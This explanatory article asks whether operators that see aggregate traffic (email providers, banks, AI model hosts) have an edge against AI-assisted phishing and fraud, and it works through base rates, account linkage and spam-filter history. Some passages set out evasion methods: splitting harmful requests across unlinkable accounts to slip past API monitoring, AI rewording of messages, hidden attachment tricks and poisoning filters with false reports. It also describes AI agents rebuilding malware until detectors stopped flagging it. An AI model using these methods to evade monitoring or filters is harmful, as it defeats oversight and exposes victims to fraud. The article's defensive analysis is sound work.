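# Do Platform Operators Who See All the Traffic Have an Edge Against AI-Enabled Abuse?

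## What platform operators see, and what an edge over attackers would be

A platform operator is a company whose service carries other people's activity. Examples include email providers, card networks, banks, messaging apps and model hosts, which are companies that run AI models on their own or rented computers and let customers send them requests. Security professionals most value operators' aggregate visibility, which is the ability to observe and compare the activity of all their users, while each user sees only their own. Email providers have used this visibility against spam for decades, and card networks have used it against stolen cards.

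Criminals and state-backed groups now use AI models for fraud, for breaking into computer networks and for phishing, or sending messages that trick people into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Google calls language models essential tools for government-backed attackers, who use them to write convincing phishing messages quickly, among other things. AI makes each attempt cheaper and better written, but it also means that one more company, the model host, may notice the attempt. People who study AI misuse disagree about whether the operators' wider view gives defenders a lasting advantage, and about which operators have it.

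### One phishing campaign, seen from several places

In 2025 OpenAI closed a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that of a hacking group that security firms call UTA0388. The targets included Taiwan's semiconductor sector, American universities and think tanks, and groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party.

The model host saw the attackers' preparations. OpenAI reported in *Cyber Operation* (2025) that the users asked for short, formally polite emails from an academic or a conference organiser, in Chinese, English and Japanese, and then asked for a softer tone or a regional term. They also wanted help with remote-control software and looked into automating mass phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead, or with which model. This partial view is typical. In a 2024 report quoted by The Washington Times (2024),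 OpenAI's investigators wrote that they mostly caught attackers in "a specific, intermediate phase of activity", after the attackers had obtained email addresses and before they sent anything.

A recipient saw one email from a plausible scholar, with a link in it. Over three months, the security firm Volexity observed dozens of the group's campaigns in five languages, according to the firm's summary, which OffSeq's *APT Meets GPT* (2025) reproduces. Most began with a link to a page on a cloud service that led to malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* (2025) reports that the campaigns included invented institutions and that some messages mixed English, Mandarin and German. Someone who saw dozens of such messages would not put them down to clumsy translation, as the recipient of a single one might.

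The recipient's email provider can see the sender, the link, and how many other mailboxes received something similar that morning, but not how the message was drafted. A bank would have seen nothing of this campaign, because the attackers wanted access, not money. In an ordinary phishing fraud, the bank sees only the final payment, such as when a customer of ten years sends her savings to an account that opened last week and six strangers have just done the same.

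Only the attackers know the whole plan, including its intent, which everyone else has to infer. But they cannot see the material that others compare them with. In this case, somebody registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that reportedly also sent phishing messages. Neither OpenAI, from its own logs, nor a recipient of the messages could have made that connection alone. Operators therefore share leads. In 2024 Microsoft passed OpenAI what it had seen on hackers' known infrastructure, and the investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), into a Cambodian scam business, began with a lead from WhatsApp.

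### What counts as an edge

An edge over attackers has to be measurable, and four measures matter: what each success costs the attacker, what share of attempts succeed, how long detection takes, and how much victims lose in total. These can move in different directions, as simple arithmetic shows.

If each attempt costs an attacker *c*, a share *p* of attempts gets past the defences, and a share *q* of those succeeds, then each success costs *c*/(*pq*) on average. Suppose 100,000 emails cost $100 to send, 1% reach an inbox, and one in 500 recipients pays. The attacker gets two victims at $50 each. A better filter then lets through only 0.1%, which raises the cost per victim to $500. But if AI cuts the cost of writing and sending emails by a factor of ten, the attacker can send a million for the same $100, reach 1,000 inboxes, and get two victims again. The filter lets through a tenth of the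 share it used to, yet victims lose as much as before. These figures are invented, but they are a reason for caution when a company advertises the percentage of attacks it blocks.

A model host can do unusually well on time to detection because it may see an attack while it is being built. OpenAI found malware it named ScopeCreep because the developer was using ChatGPT to speed up the work. Industry partners took down the repository that distributed it at what looked like an early stage.

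A defender's edge is structural if it comes from position rather than skill, so that it would remain even if the attacker had equally good engineers and AI. Clever detection software often doesn't provide such an edge. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-linked espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products were flagging its malware, and rebuilt the malware until they no longer did. The group could test privately against detections it already knew about. Nobody outside an email provider can privately test against a system that compares millions of mailboxes. An attacker has to send real messages and see which arrive, and every test gives the provider more evidence.

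### Five questions to ask of any operator

Seeing the traffic is not enough by itself. Whether it becomes an edge depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Must the abuse pass through the operator? Here it matters who chose the operator. The victim chose the email provider and the bank, so an attacker who wants that victim has to go through them. They are downstream operators: the abuse reaches them after the AI has done its part. The attacker chose the AI model, and can choose another. OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo said that because attackers use several models, investigators get "just a glimpse" of how they use any one of them, as Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reported.

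2. Is the abuse repeated? Comparison needs something to compare. A fraud that depends on thousands of similar messages gives an operator thousands of chances to notice it, while a single well-researched email to a finance director may look like nothing at all. (How pooled traffic yields a signal, and how many false alarms come with it, is a matter of statistics.)

3. Can the operator link the acts? Linkage means establishing that separate accounts or requests belong to the same actor. Without it, one large operation looks like many small customers. Attackers know this. The studio behind a network of more than 20 deceptive dating apps, which Anthropic uncovered in 2026, varied the names inside its code from app to app to defeat the similarity checks that app stores run.

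4. Does the operator learn the outcome? Email providers get spam reports and card networks get disputed charges. This feedback tells them, late and imperfectly, which of their guesses were right. A model host rarely gets any. It sees a polite email to a professor and never hears whether the professor opened the attachment.

5. Can the operator act, and does it want to? Closing an account sometimes comes too late. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used its model Claude to write a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, but the finished platform ran on the customer's own machines with a local AI model, and the ban did not touch it. As for wanting to, every false positive (a legitimate user whom the system marks as an abuser) costs the operator a customer's goodwill, while the losses from missed abuse often fall on somebody else.

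For the UTA0388 campaign, the model host rates well on repetition but poorly on passage and feedback, while the recipients' email providers rate well on all three. Linkage was partly due to luck, because an email address was reused.

### Hosted and open-weight models

What an operator sees depends on whether the AI model runs on a company's computers or on the user's own. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set by training. The weights of a hosted model stay on the company's computers, and customers' software sends requests through an interface called an API. The host can read those requests (unless it has agreed to zero data retention, under which it does not keep them), refuse some, and close accounts. It can also route requests to a different model. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* explains that when Anthropic released Fable 5, the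 public version of its powerful Mythos model, in June 2026, it sent queries on risky topics to a weaker model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy, retrain it so that it no longer refuses, and leave no record with the developer. Many people still use open-weight models through a hosting company, which sees what any model host sees. An attacker who runs a private copy gives up some capability. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and the gap has narrowed since.

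### At the model or downstream?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for putting defences downstream of the model. They point out that phishing emails "are just regular emails". One may say that a project deadline is close and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never receives. A model that had to refuse every phishing email would have to refuse to write emails at all, including marketing emails. A model trained to guess at intent would turn away some innocent users and still help some patient attackers. The sensible place to defend is where the output has to arrive, which for phishing means using email scanners and lists of known malicious links.

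Narayanan and Kapoor do not extend this to the model host. They call it "a far easier technical problem" to monitor queries and identify malicious use afterwards than to build safety into the model. An analyst reviewing an account may have hundreds of queries to examine instead of one, can take days, and can sometimes compare the queries with an attack that has since happened. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They also said that nobody outside the companies had reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked.

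Companies have since published case studies, and the dating-app network illustrates both halves of the argument. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude produced about 2.36 million messages for more than 4,700 invented personas, who talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic wrote that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". No refusal rule applied to single messages would have separated this business from an honest one, but the host could find the pattern across accounts. Companies choose which case studies to publish, so readers cannot tell from them how many such networks the companies missed.

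Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument but objects to the blanket form of the claim. Some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and it takes skill to tell which. The two sides are closer on specific examples than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor want models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, because that content is harmful however it is used. They also think a blanket refusal to generate nudes is a worthwhile trade, but that a refusal to write emails would be absurd, because the cases differ in how much harm is done by refusing a legitimate request. Developers have mostly settled on combining several measures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025), written at Google DeepMind, combines security for the weights, access restrictions,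 monitoring and safety training. The position paper *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) recommends layering controls because each kind fails in its own way when used alone.

Some AI safety researchers go further and would keep the most dangerous models behind an API so that somebody can monitor their use. They argue that this can work even if the model can sometimes be tricked. Suppose that an amateur needs 100 requests for help to build a biological weapon, and that monitoring catches each harmful request with a probability of only 5%. The chance of getting through all 100 unnoticed is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A weak detector is therefore enough if the attacker has to make many requests and the first catch ends the project. But if the attacker spreads the requests over 100 accounts that the host cannot connect, the host will close only about five of them,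 and the other 95 or so requests will be answered. The calculation also assumes that the harm takes many requests. If a more capable model could provide the same help in two, the chance of catching the attacker would be less than 10%.

The arrangement also does nothing about models that are already public. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restriction "relies on a single chokepoint" and, with open-weight models only months behind, provides at most a few months to strengthen everything else. *AI security policy* similarly rates the guardrails on hosted models as modestly effective and predicts that sophisticated users will turn to open ones. Hugging Face, which distributes open models and has a commercial interest in the question, adds that openness gives defenders the same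 class of tools that attackers can get.

Those who favour downstream defences have the stronger argument on phishing, because the company that runs the inbox sees each message arrive, whichever model wrote it. Their argument is harder to make for biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan propose better screening of orders for synthetic biology materials, which is also a downstream defence, but a supplier may get only one order from a given attacker, while an email provider gets thousands of messages. The hundred requests to the model may then be the only repeated behaviour anyone can observe, so a few months' delay before an open-weight model can answer them matters more than it does for phishing.

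## How pooled traffic reveals abuse that single victims cannot see

Repeated behaviour helps an operator only if the operator can pick it out from a large service's traffic, which is nearly all legitimate. The share of activity that is abusive, called the base rate, is often no more than one act in thousands. At that rate, even a detector that seems very accurate raises mostly false alarms. Operators get around this problem largely by comparing accounts, which no single victim can do.

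### Rare abuse and false alarms

The classic treatment is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), on software that detects computer break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small office whose machines write a million log records a day and suffer two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records, so only about 20 records matter. If the software recognises all 20 and raises a false alarm on only one innocent record in 100,000, a third of its alarms will still be false. If it errs on one innocent record in 1,000, about 98% of its alarms will be false, and the person on duty will stop checking them. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit how useful such a system can be. Faster computers would increase the share of false alarms, because they would write more logs without attracting proportionally more intruders.

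Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to use here in the form of odds, meaning the number of abusive accounts for each legitimate one:

odds after a signal = odds before it × (how often abusers show the signal ÷ how often legitimate users show it)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an operator has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are abusive. The odds that any given account is abusive are about 1 to 10,000. A detector catches 99% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones, so its likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.001, or 990. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives odds of about 1 to 10 that a flagged account is abusive. Only about 9% of flagged accounts are therefore abusive, and an operator that closed them all would close about ten legitimate accounts for every abusive one.

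A second signal could be whether an account pays with a card that other accounts also use. If abusive accounts are 100 times as likely as legitimate ones to do this, and card sharing is independent of whatever set off the detector, the odds that an account showing both signals is abusive rise to about 10 to 1, so about 91% of such accounts are abusive. The table gives the counts if 80% of abusive accounts and 0.8% of legitimate ones share a card.

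| Accounts (illustrative) | Abusive | Legitimate | Share abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the detector | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Flagged, and sharing a card | 79 | 8 | 91% |
| The same, if the two signals overlap | 79 | 200 | 28% |

The second signal is visible only to someone who can compare many accounts. A reviewer who opens one account sees a valid card but cannot tell that it also pays for eleven others. Size would not help without such comparisons, because an operator ten times as large, with the same base rate of abuse and the same detector, has ten times as many abusers and ten times as many false alarms.

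The last row of the table shows what happens when the signals are not independent. A company might buy 200 accounts on one card and have its staff send near-identical requests from a template. Those accounts trip the detector and share a card for the same innocent reason. If a fifth of the wrongly flagged accounts are like this, a shared card is only four times as common among flagged abusers as among flagged innocents, and abusers make up only 28% of the flagged accounts that share a card. If the second signal repeated the first, the figure would stay at 9%. An operator therefore needs to measure the second signal's ratio among accounts that the first has already flagged. An operator that multiplies the ratios of ten overlapping signals as if they were independent will often flag innocent accounts with high confidence.

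Sometimes an operator can get more evidence by waiting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* applies the base-rate problem to users and notes that acting on every alarm is costly, while ignoring alarms makes the system useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for responding to alarms. Waiting also gives an attacker time to use.

### What size buys

A large operator also learns of an attack sooner. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an email provider blocks a campaign after 20 complaints, and that 1% of recipients complain. The provider then has to deliver 2,000 of the messages to its own users before it acts. If it hosts 30% of all the recipients, this happens after the attacker has sent about 6,700 messages. A provider with 0.3% of the recipients reacts after about 670,000. In general, the attacker can send *N* = *k*/(*rs*) messages before a provider acts, where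 *k* is the number of complaints needed, *r* the share of recipients who complain and *s* the provider's share of recipients. The large provider would block a campaign of 100,000 messages early on, while the small provider would get only about three complaints and never block it.

Returns diminish as an operator grows. Going from 0.3% of recipients to 30% lets it react about 660,000 messages sooner, while doubling from 30% to 60% gains only about 3,300 more. Pooling also helps only when an attack is repeated. One email to one finance director produces a hundredth of a complaint on average, whoever runs the mailbox. At these settings, a campaign of fewer than 2,000 messages would not be expected to reach the threshold even at a provider that hosted every mailbox in the world. Lowering the threshold to a single complaint would not solve this, because people also report newsletters they signed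 up for and forgot.

Google (2019) reported that many of the phishing campaigns aimed at Gmail users targeted only a few dozen people. In their talk slides on this research, *Deconstructing the phishing campaigns that target Gmail users*, Bursztein and Oliveira (2019) called these hand-crafted campaigns "boutique phishing", as opposed to automated bulk phishing with thousands of targets. At the complaint rate assumed above, a campaign against 30 people would produce a third of a complaint on average. To catch it, the provider needs something in the message that it has already seen in another attack.

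Small operators can try to make up for their size by pooling reports. Thomas, Amira and colleagues (2016), in *The Abuse Sharing Economy*, measured how much this helps, using six Google services as stand-ins for separate companies. Over two weeks in April 2015, the six reported 45 million abusive IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet. An average service could have blocked 14% of its abuse using only the other services' reports. The figure was at most 13% for Gmail spam and 43% for fake accounts. Most of the machines that attacked one service were not attacking the others, contrary to the researchers' starting assumption that criminals would put each hijacked computer to every possible use.

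Acting on the pooled reports was harder still. Of the abusive addresses, 62% also sent legitimate traffic, and 66% were abusive for only a day before the device behind them moved to another address. Thomas and colleagues therefore warned against blocking addresses outright and suggested using the reports as one signal among others. Their results cover only IP addresses, which go out of date quickly. Pooled reports of links or bank accounts might be more or less useful.

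### Accounts that act together

Much abuse needs many accounts, so the operator has to work out which accounts are linked. A shared IP address is weak evidence of a link. In *One IP address, many users*, written for the network company Cloudflare, Giotsas and Fayed explain that hundreds or thousands of people may now share a single address, because internet providers and VPNs put many customers behind it. Shared timing adds a good deal of evidence. Facebook published two systems based on it in the early 2010s, before attackers had language models.

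*CopyCatch* (2013) looked for fake "likes" sold to the owners of Facebook pages. It used only records of which users had liked which pages, and when. Groups of accounts that liked the same pages at about the same times stood out, whatever their profiles looked like. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes its successor, SynchroTrap, which extended the method to actions that an account can repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos.

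SynchroTrap reduces every action to who acted, when, and with what object. The object is either something the attacker has to use, such as an IP address, or something the attacker wants to promote, such as a page. Two actions by different accounts match if they involve the same object within a set time, for instance an hour. The system then computes how similar two accounts were over a week by dividing the number of matched actions by the number of distinct actions the two took between them (Jaccard similarity). If one account uploads 10 photos and another uploads 12, and 8 of these match, the similarity is 8/(10 + 12 − 8), or 57%.

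Next, SynchroTrap links every pair of accounts whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Accounts joined by a chain of these links form a cluster, so an account has to resemble only one member to join. The system discards small clusters, which may be coincidence. Facebook's security team set the minimum at 200 accounts after finding that nearly all the accounts in larger clusters were malicious. SynchroTrap compares only accounts that touched the same object, because comparing all of Facebook's 600 million daily users with each other would have meant some 180 quadrillion pairs. This restriction also removes many chances for coincidence.

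In August 2013 the system found 1,156 campaigns and more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's security specialists checked random samples by hand and confirmed more than 99% of those accounts as malicious. One group of 450 accounts had uploaded spam photos for diet pills, switching between a few IP addresses over a week. Many of the accounts belonged to real people. In one application, specialists found that attackers had hijacked nearly two-thirds of the accounts they classified, through malware or by tricking the owners, and had created fewer than a third. Someone who inspected a hijacked account would have found a real name, real friends and years of ordinary activity.

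The 99% figure is the system's precision, the share of flagged accounts that were abusive. It does not measure how many abusive accounts the system missed, and the rule about 200 accounts made it miss every small group.

Attackers act in step because it is cheap. They rent machines by the hour, and their customers want a certain number of followers by a certain date. Spreading the actions over more time or more addresses makes a campaign cost more and earn less. Cao and colleagues also proved that SynchroTrap limits how many accounts can use one address or promote one page without detection, even if the attacker has unlimited accounts. However, with their example values of a one-week period and one-hour windows, the limit is more than 10^49 accounts, which is too high to be of practical help. The attacker's budget is what protects the operator. AI may reduce the cost of human labour, but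 it does less to reduce the rent for machines and addresses or to ease a customer's deadline.

### What AI rewording hides, and what it leaves

To count complaints about a campaign, an operator has to decide which messages belong to it. The easiest test is identical text, but attackers can easily defeat it by using AI to reword each message. Suppose the attacker in the example above writes 100 versions of the email and sends each equally often. If the provider with 30% of recipients counts complaints by text, each version has to collect 20 complaints separately, which takes about 670,000 sent messages. A provider a hundredth of its size would need the same number if the emails were all identical. But if all the versions contain the same link and the larger provider counts complaints by link, it again needs only 6,700.

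Attackers do reword their messages. In *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the email security company Barracuda and researchers at Columbia and Chicago estimated that AI had written 51% of the spam in their data by April 2025. They trained their detectors by assuming that people wrote nearly all emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They found reworded variants of the same message, and thought that attackers were testing which wording got past defences and drew more clicks.

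Rewording also weakens filters that judge a message by its language. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites tests in which established filters, including Gmail's, became substantially less accurate after a language model rephrased the phishing emails. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that AI-written phishing resembled legitimate email more closely than older phishing did. The researchers generated the AI-written emails themselves, so these may differ from what criminals send.

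An attacker can go further and write a different message for every person. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* tested this on 7,700 participants. Researchers searched the web for information about each participant, starting from their email address, and had a model write them an individual message. Participants clicked on these messages almost three times as often as on generic phishing, whether a person or a model had written the generic version. Individual messages also give the operator no repeated text to count.

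The attacker still has to direct the victim to a web address, and this leaves traces that do not depend on the message's wording. Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025) describes a campaign that Microsoft blocked in August 2025. The attackers used a small business's hijacked email account, addressed each message to that same account and hid the real recipients in the blind-copy field. The attachment looked like a PDF but was an image file containing code. The code encoded its instructions as strings of business words such as "revenue" and "shares", and Microsoft's analysis tool concluded that an AI had probably written it. Microsoft had not seen this disguise before, but the code led to a domain that the company had already linked to phishing. Microsoft also treated the odd addressing and the misleading file name as warning signs.

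The case shows why this can work but not how often, because Microsoft sells the filter and chose to write about a campaign that the filter stopped. AI makes words and code easy to produce, but the attacker also needs a web address, a server and, for fraud, an account that can receive money. Replacing any of these takes money or effort, so attackers tend to reuse them. In May 2026 Microsoft linked an attack of 4,500 emails, nearly all sent to South Africa, to a broader campaign because the two had similar themes and infrastructure.

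Some frauds give an email provider little evidence. In business email compromise, an attacker typically writes to a senior employee and asks for a transfer, so the message may contain no link or attachment. Barracuda put the AI-written share of these emails at 14% in April 2025, well below the figure for spam. When each email is written individually, the detail that repeats is the account receiving the money. A bank can compare payments to that account, but the email provider would first have to find the account number in the conversation, which may not include it.

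### Late, missing and false feedback

Operators learn which signals to trust from feedback, but the feedback often comes too late. According to *Phishing emails*, a press report on Google's 2019 research, a bulk phishing campaign typically lasts 13 hours and a boutique campaign seven minutes. Hardly anyone reports an email within seven minutes. Email providers can repair some of the damage afterwards. Microsoft can remove a delivered message from the mailbox when it learns something new, and can recheck a link when someone clicks on it. A model host can't take back an answer in this way, because the customer already has it.

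Victims who have not noticed a fraud do not complain, so a system that treats silence as approval will learn to classify the attack as harmless.

Attackers also gather feedback, and Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes how they constantly probed Google's filters. One spammer noticed that if an email contained the same multipart attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last one. He added a first part full of links to reputable websites, which the filter could read but the recipient could not see. Bursztein recommends telling senders as little as possible about why something failed, delaying any feedback, and limiting how much anyone can test from one account or address. He adds that such limits have fed a black market in accounts and addresses. An attacker who can buy a thousand accounts can spread small tests across them, so the operator again has to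 link those accounts to one attacker.

The reports may be false. Bursztein counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 in which spammers tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled just 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a filter that learns from examples, useless. Attackers also use reports against innocent targets. In 2017 a group from the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's score in app stores.

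Large operators are better placed here than small ones, because an attacker who wants to supply one per cent of the training data needs only a handful of messages at a small company but millions at a provider the size of Gmail. The operator can also look for accounts that file false reports together, as it looks for any other coordinated group. Bursztein also advises capping the influence of any one user or address, comparing each new version of a filter with the old one on the same traffic, and never imposing a penalty on the basis of reports alone.

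### Abuse that nobody labelled

The limit that operators find hardest to see comes from how detectors learn. Most detectors train on past cases that the operator has labelled as abusive or legitimate. Abuse that slipped through is missing from the abusive examples, and may even be labelled legitimate, which would train the detector to let more of it pass. Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues made this objection to most existing methods for finding fake and hijacked accounts in *Towards Detecting Anomalous User Behavior in Online Social Networks*. The detector's measured accuracy can still look excellent, because the operator measures it against the same labels.

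SynchroTrap gives an idea of how large this blind spot can be. Because it needs no labelled examples, Facebook could compare the accounts it found with those its existing detectors had caught. Those detectors had missed 76% of the accounts SynchroTrap found giving fake likes and 98% of those it found through their logins. Facebook had money, a specialised security team and complete records of its own traffic, but it had not yet analysed those records in the way that revealed these accounts.

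Checking accounts at random would in principle measure what a detector misses, but abuse is so rare that this would take a very large number of reviews. At the hypothetical operator with a million accounts, a reviewer would have to examine about 10,000 accounts to find one abuser, and the detector would almost certainly have flagged that account already, because it misses only one abusive account in the entire million.

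Anomaly detection, which looks for unusual behaviour instead of known abuse, can catch some attacks that an operator did not foresee. When the price of bitcoin soared in 2017, criminals began to mine it on Google's cloud computers, using stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts. Google had not foreseen this, according to Bursztein, but its anomaly detection picked up the mining because a computer's use of resources changes sharply when it starts to mine. Axelsson pointed out in 2000 that an attacker who moves gradually can train such a system to treat the attack as normal. Anomaly detection also misses abuse that looks ordinary, such as a request to an AI model for a polite email to a professor.

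## Email: filtering spam and phishing at provider scale

The wording of a polite email to a professor may not show whether it is spam or phishing, but her email provider can also see which server delivered it, which domain (the part of the address after the @ sign) sent it, what that domain has sent other users, and where the links lead. Anyone with a mailbox can check some of these things, but others, such as the domain's history with other users, require a company that handles many people's mail.

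### What a provider does with a message

A message starts with a connection from another server. The provider sees that server's IP address before it accepts any text, and can refuse the connection if the address has a history of sending spam.

The provider then uses three standards to check whether the message comes from the domain it names. Under SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. Under DKIM, the sending server signs each message cryptographically, and the receiving provider checks the signature against a key the domain's owner published. Under DMARC, the owner publishes instructions for handling a message that names the domain as its sender but passes neither check.

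These standards make it hard to forge a bank's domain, but anyone can register a similar-looking domain and authenticate it correctly. The provider therefore also judges the sender's reputation by how long the domain has been sending mail, how much it has sent, and how often recipients have complained.

The provider next checks the text, links and attachments. Google reports that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next, so a list of known bad files soon goes out of date. The provider may also delay doubtful messages. According to ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*, Gmail held back fewer than 0.05% of messages for a slower analysis, which included comparing their links with others. After delivery, users can report a message, and the provider can remove copies from other mailboxes.

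| Step | What a filter for one mailbox can do | What many users' mail adds |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Look up the address in a list that others compile | The evidence for such a list |
| Authentication | All of it | Nothing, except the power to make senders adopt it |
| Sender reputation | Recognise people who have written before | A record of senders who are new to this recipient |
| Text | Read it and judge it | Similar messages to other people |
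| Links and attachments | Open and inspect them | Earlier sightings in other attacks |
| User reports | Learn from its own user's mistakes | A warning for everyone else |
| Removal after delivery | Remove what its own user has noticed | Removal before other users open their copies |

### From blocklists to reputation

In the late 1990s, before any of them worked for a very large provider, email administrators began to share lists of IP addresses that had sent spam. Any mail server could consult these blocklists. Spammers whose own servers were listed had to send from other people's computers, and *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) credits the blocklists with driving spammers to build modern botnets, networks of hijacked devices that a criminal controls remotely.

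The researchers also measured how well a shared blocklist worked against the Storm botnet. Of 40,864 hijacked computers that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the Composite Blocking List at some point. Most of those were already on it when the researchers first saw them receive orders to send spam, and half of those listed later were added within an hour and a half. But the list could protect only domains that used it, and a large number of small domains seemed to have no effective filter. They accepted most of the botnet's spam both before and after the computers sending it were listed.

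Personal filters based on Bayes' rule spread in the early 2000s. The user sorted mail into spam and legitimate messages, and the software counted how often each word appeared in each pile. It then combined the evidence from all the words in a new message to judge whether it was spam. An accountant's filter might treat "invoice" as harmless, while a teenager's might treat it as suspicious. Spammers could not see a user's piles, so they could not easily tell which words would get through. But each user had to train the filter, and it could recognise a new kind of spam only after some had arrived.

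Spammers responded by varying their text. The Storm botnet's controllers sent out templates and word lists, and each hijacked computer used them to assemble a different message for every recipient. Automatic rewording is more than a decade older than ChatGPT, although the results used to read much worse.

The webmail companies had an advantage over blocklists and personal filters because they held the messages, senders' histories and users' complaints in one place. One user's complaint could protect millions of others, and a filter could judge a message by its sender and links even if nobody had seen its wording before. In 2015 Google said less than 0.1% of the mail in an average Gmail inbox was spam, as Van Allen (2015) reported in *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam*.

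### What it cost to make one sale

Spam continued, but filtering changed who could make money from it. To find out how many spam emails lead to a sale, Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. These computers fetched their orders through other hijacked computers, which acted as intermediaries. The researchers ran eight intermediaries of their own and changed the links in the spam orders to point to harmless copies of the advertised websites. This let them count visitors and attempted purchases without adding to the volume of spam.

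The largest campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Over 26 days it targeted about 348 million addresses, and receiving servers accepted roughly 83 million of the messages. These led to 10,522 visits to the website and 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.4 million addresses targeted.

The researchers had also added their own test mailboxes to the address lists. Gmail let about 68 of every million pharmacy messages into the inbox, Yahoo about 17 and Hotmail none. A filtering appliance at the researchers' department, set slightly looser than usual, let through about 1,300 per million. Kanich and colleagues warn against ranking services on one short campaign, but the large providers did better, as one would expect if seeing more mail helps.

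At the time, spammers for hire charged just under $80 to deliver a million messages. At that price, sending enough spam to make one sale would have cost nearly $1,000. Each sale was worth about $100, of which the advertiser might keep half. The researchers calculated that hiring a spammer would be profitable only at a twentieth of that price. They suspected that Storm's owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so avoided paying the market price. They estimated sales of about $7,000 a day by scaling up from the 1.5% of the botnet they could observe.

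Filters only partly explain the low yield, since just one visitor in 376 tried to buy anything. But they helped turn spam from a business open to anyone with a mailing list into one for people who controlled a botnet. That made spammers vulnerable to measures other than filtering, as the 2008 shutdown of the hosting company McColo showed and later research on the banks behind spam-advertised shops confirmed.

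### Making bulk senders identify themselves

A very large provider can also set rules for senders who are not its customers. In Kumaran (2023), *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, Google announced that anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses would have to authenticate them, let recipients unsubscribe with one click, and keep spam complaints below a threshold. Yahoo backed the same changes, which took effect from February 2024. Businesses could not ignore the rules because so many of their customers used Gmail or Yahoo, whereas a provider with a few thousand mailboxes could not have forced anyone to comply.

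Using a complaint threshold also depends on the provider's size. An earlier version of Google's guidance set the threshold at 0.3%, above which a sender could no longer get help with delivery problems. Someone who sends 5,000 messages exceeds it with 16 complaints. A small provider that receives 20 of the sender's messages cannot measure such a low rate.

Authentication rose quickly. Google saw unauthenticated messages fall by 75% after it began requiring some form of authentication in 2022. They fell by another 65%, or 265 billion messages over the year, after the 2024 rules, according to Google figures in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Valimail, which sells authentication services, counted 2.5 million domains that newly published authentication or DMARC records in the first 60 days of 2024. Google announced stricter enforcement from November 2025,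 including rejection of some messages, in its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

All these figures measure compliance, and a phisher can comply too. The rules allow a DMARC policy of "none", under which a domain's owner asks other providers to take no action against forgeries. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) offers the closest thing to a measure of harm, reporting that Gmail users flagged 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Google had also introduced new AI filters that year, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the sender rules. The rules do attach more mail to a domain whose history the provider can track, so a phisher who ruins one domain's reputation has to buy another.

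### AI-written email and the filters

Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* that AI wrote about half of spam by 2025. They studied emails that Barracuda had already detected as malicious, so their figures measure how much of the caught mail was AI-written, not whether AI-written mail escapes detection more often. The AI-written emails were more formal and contained fewer mistakes but were no more urgent in tone, so Barracuda concluded that attackers were mainly polishing their English. Shein (2025) reports in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, was not worried by the growth in AI-written spam as long as it remained text.

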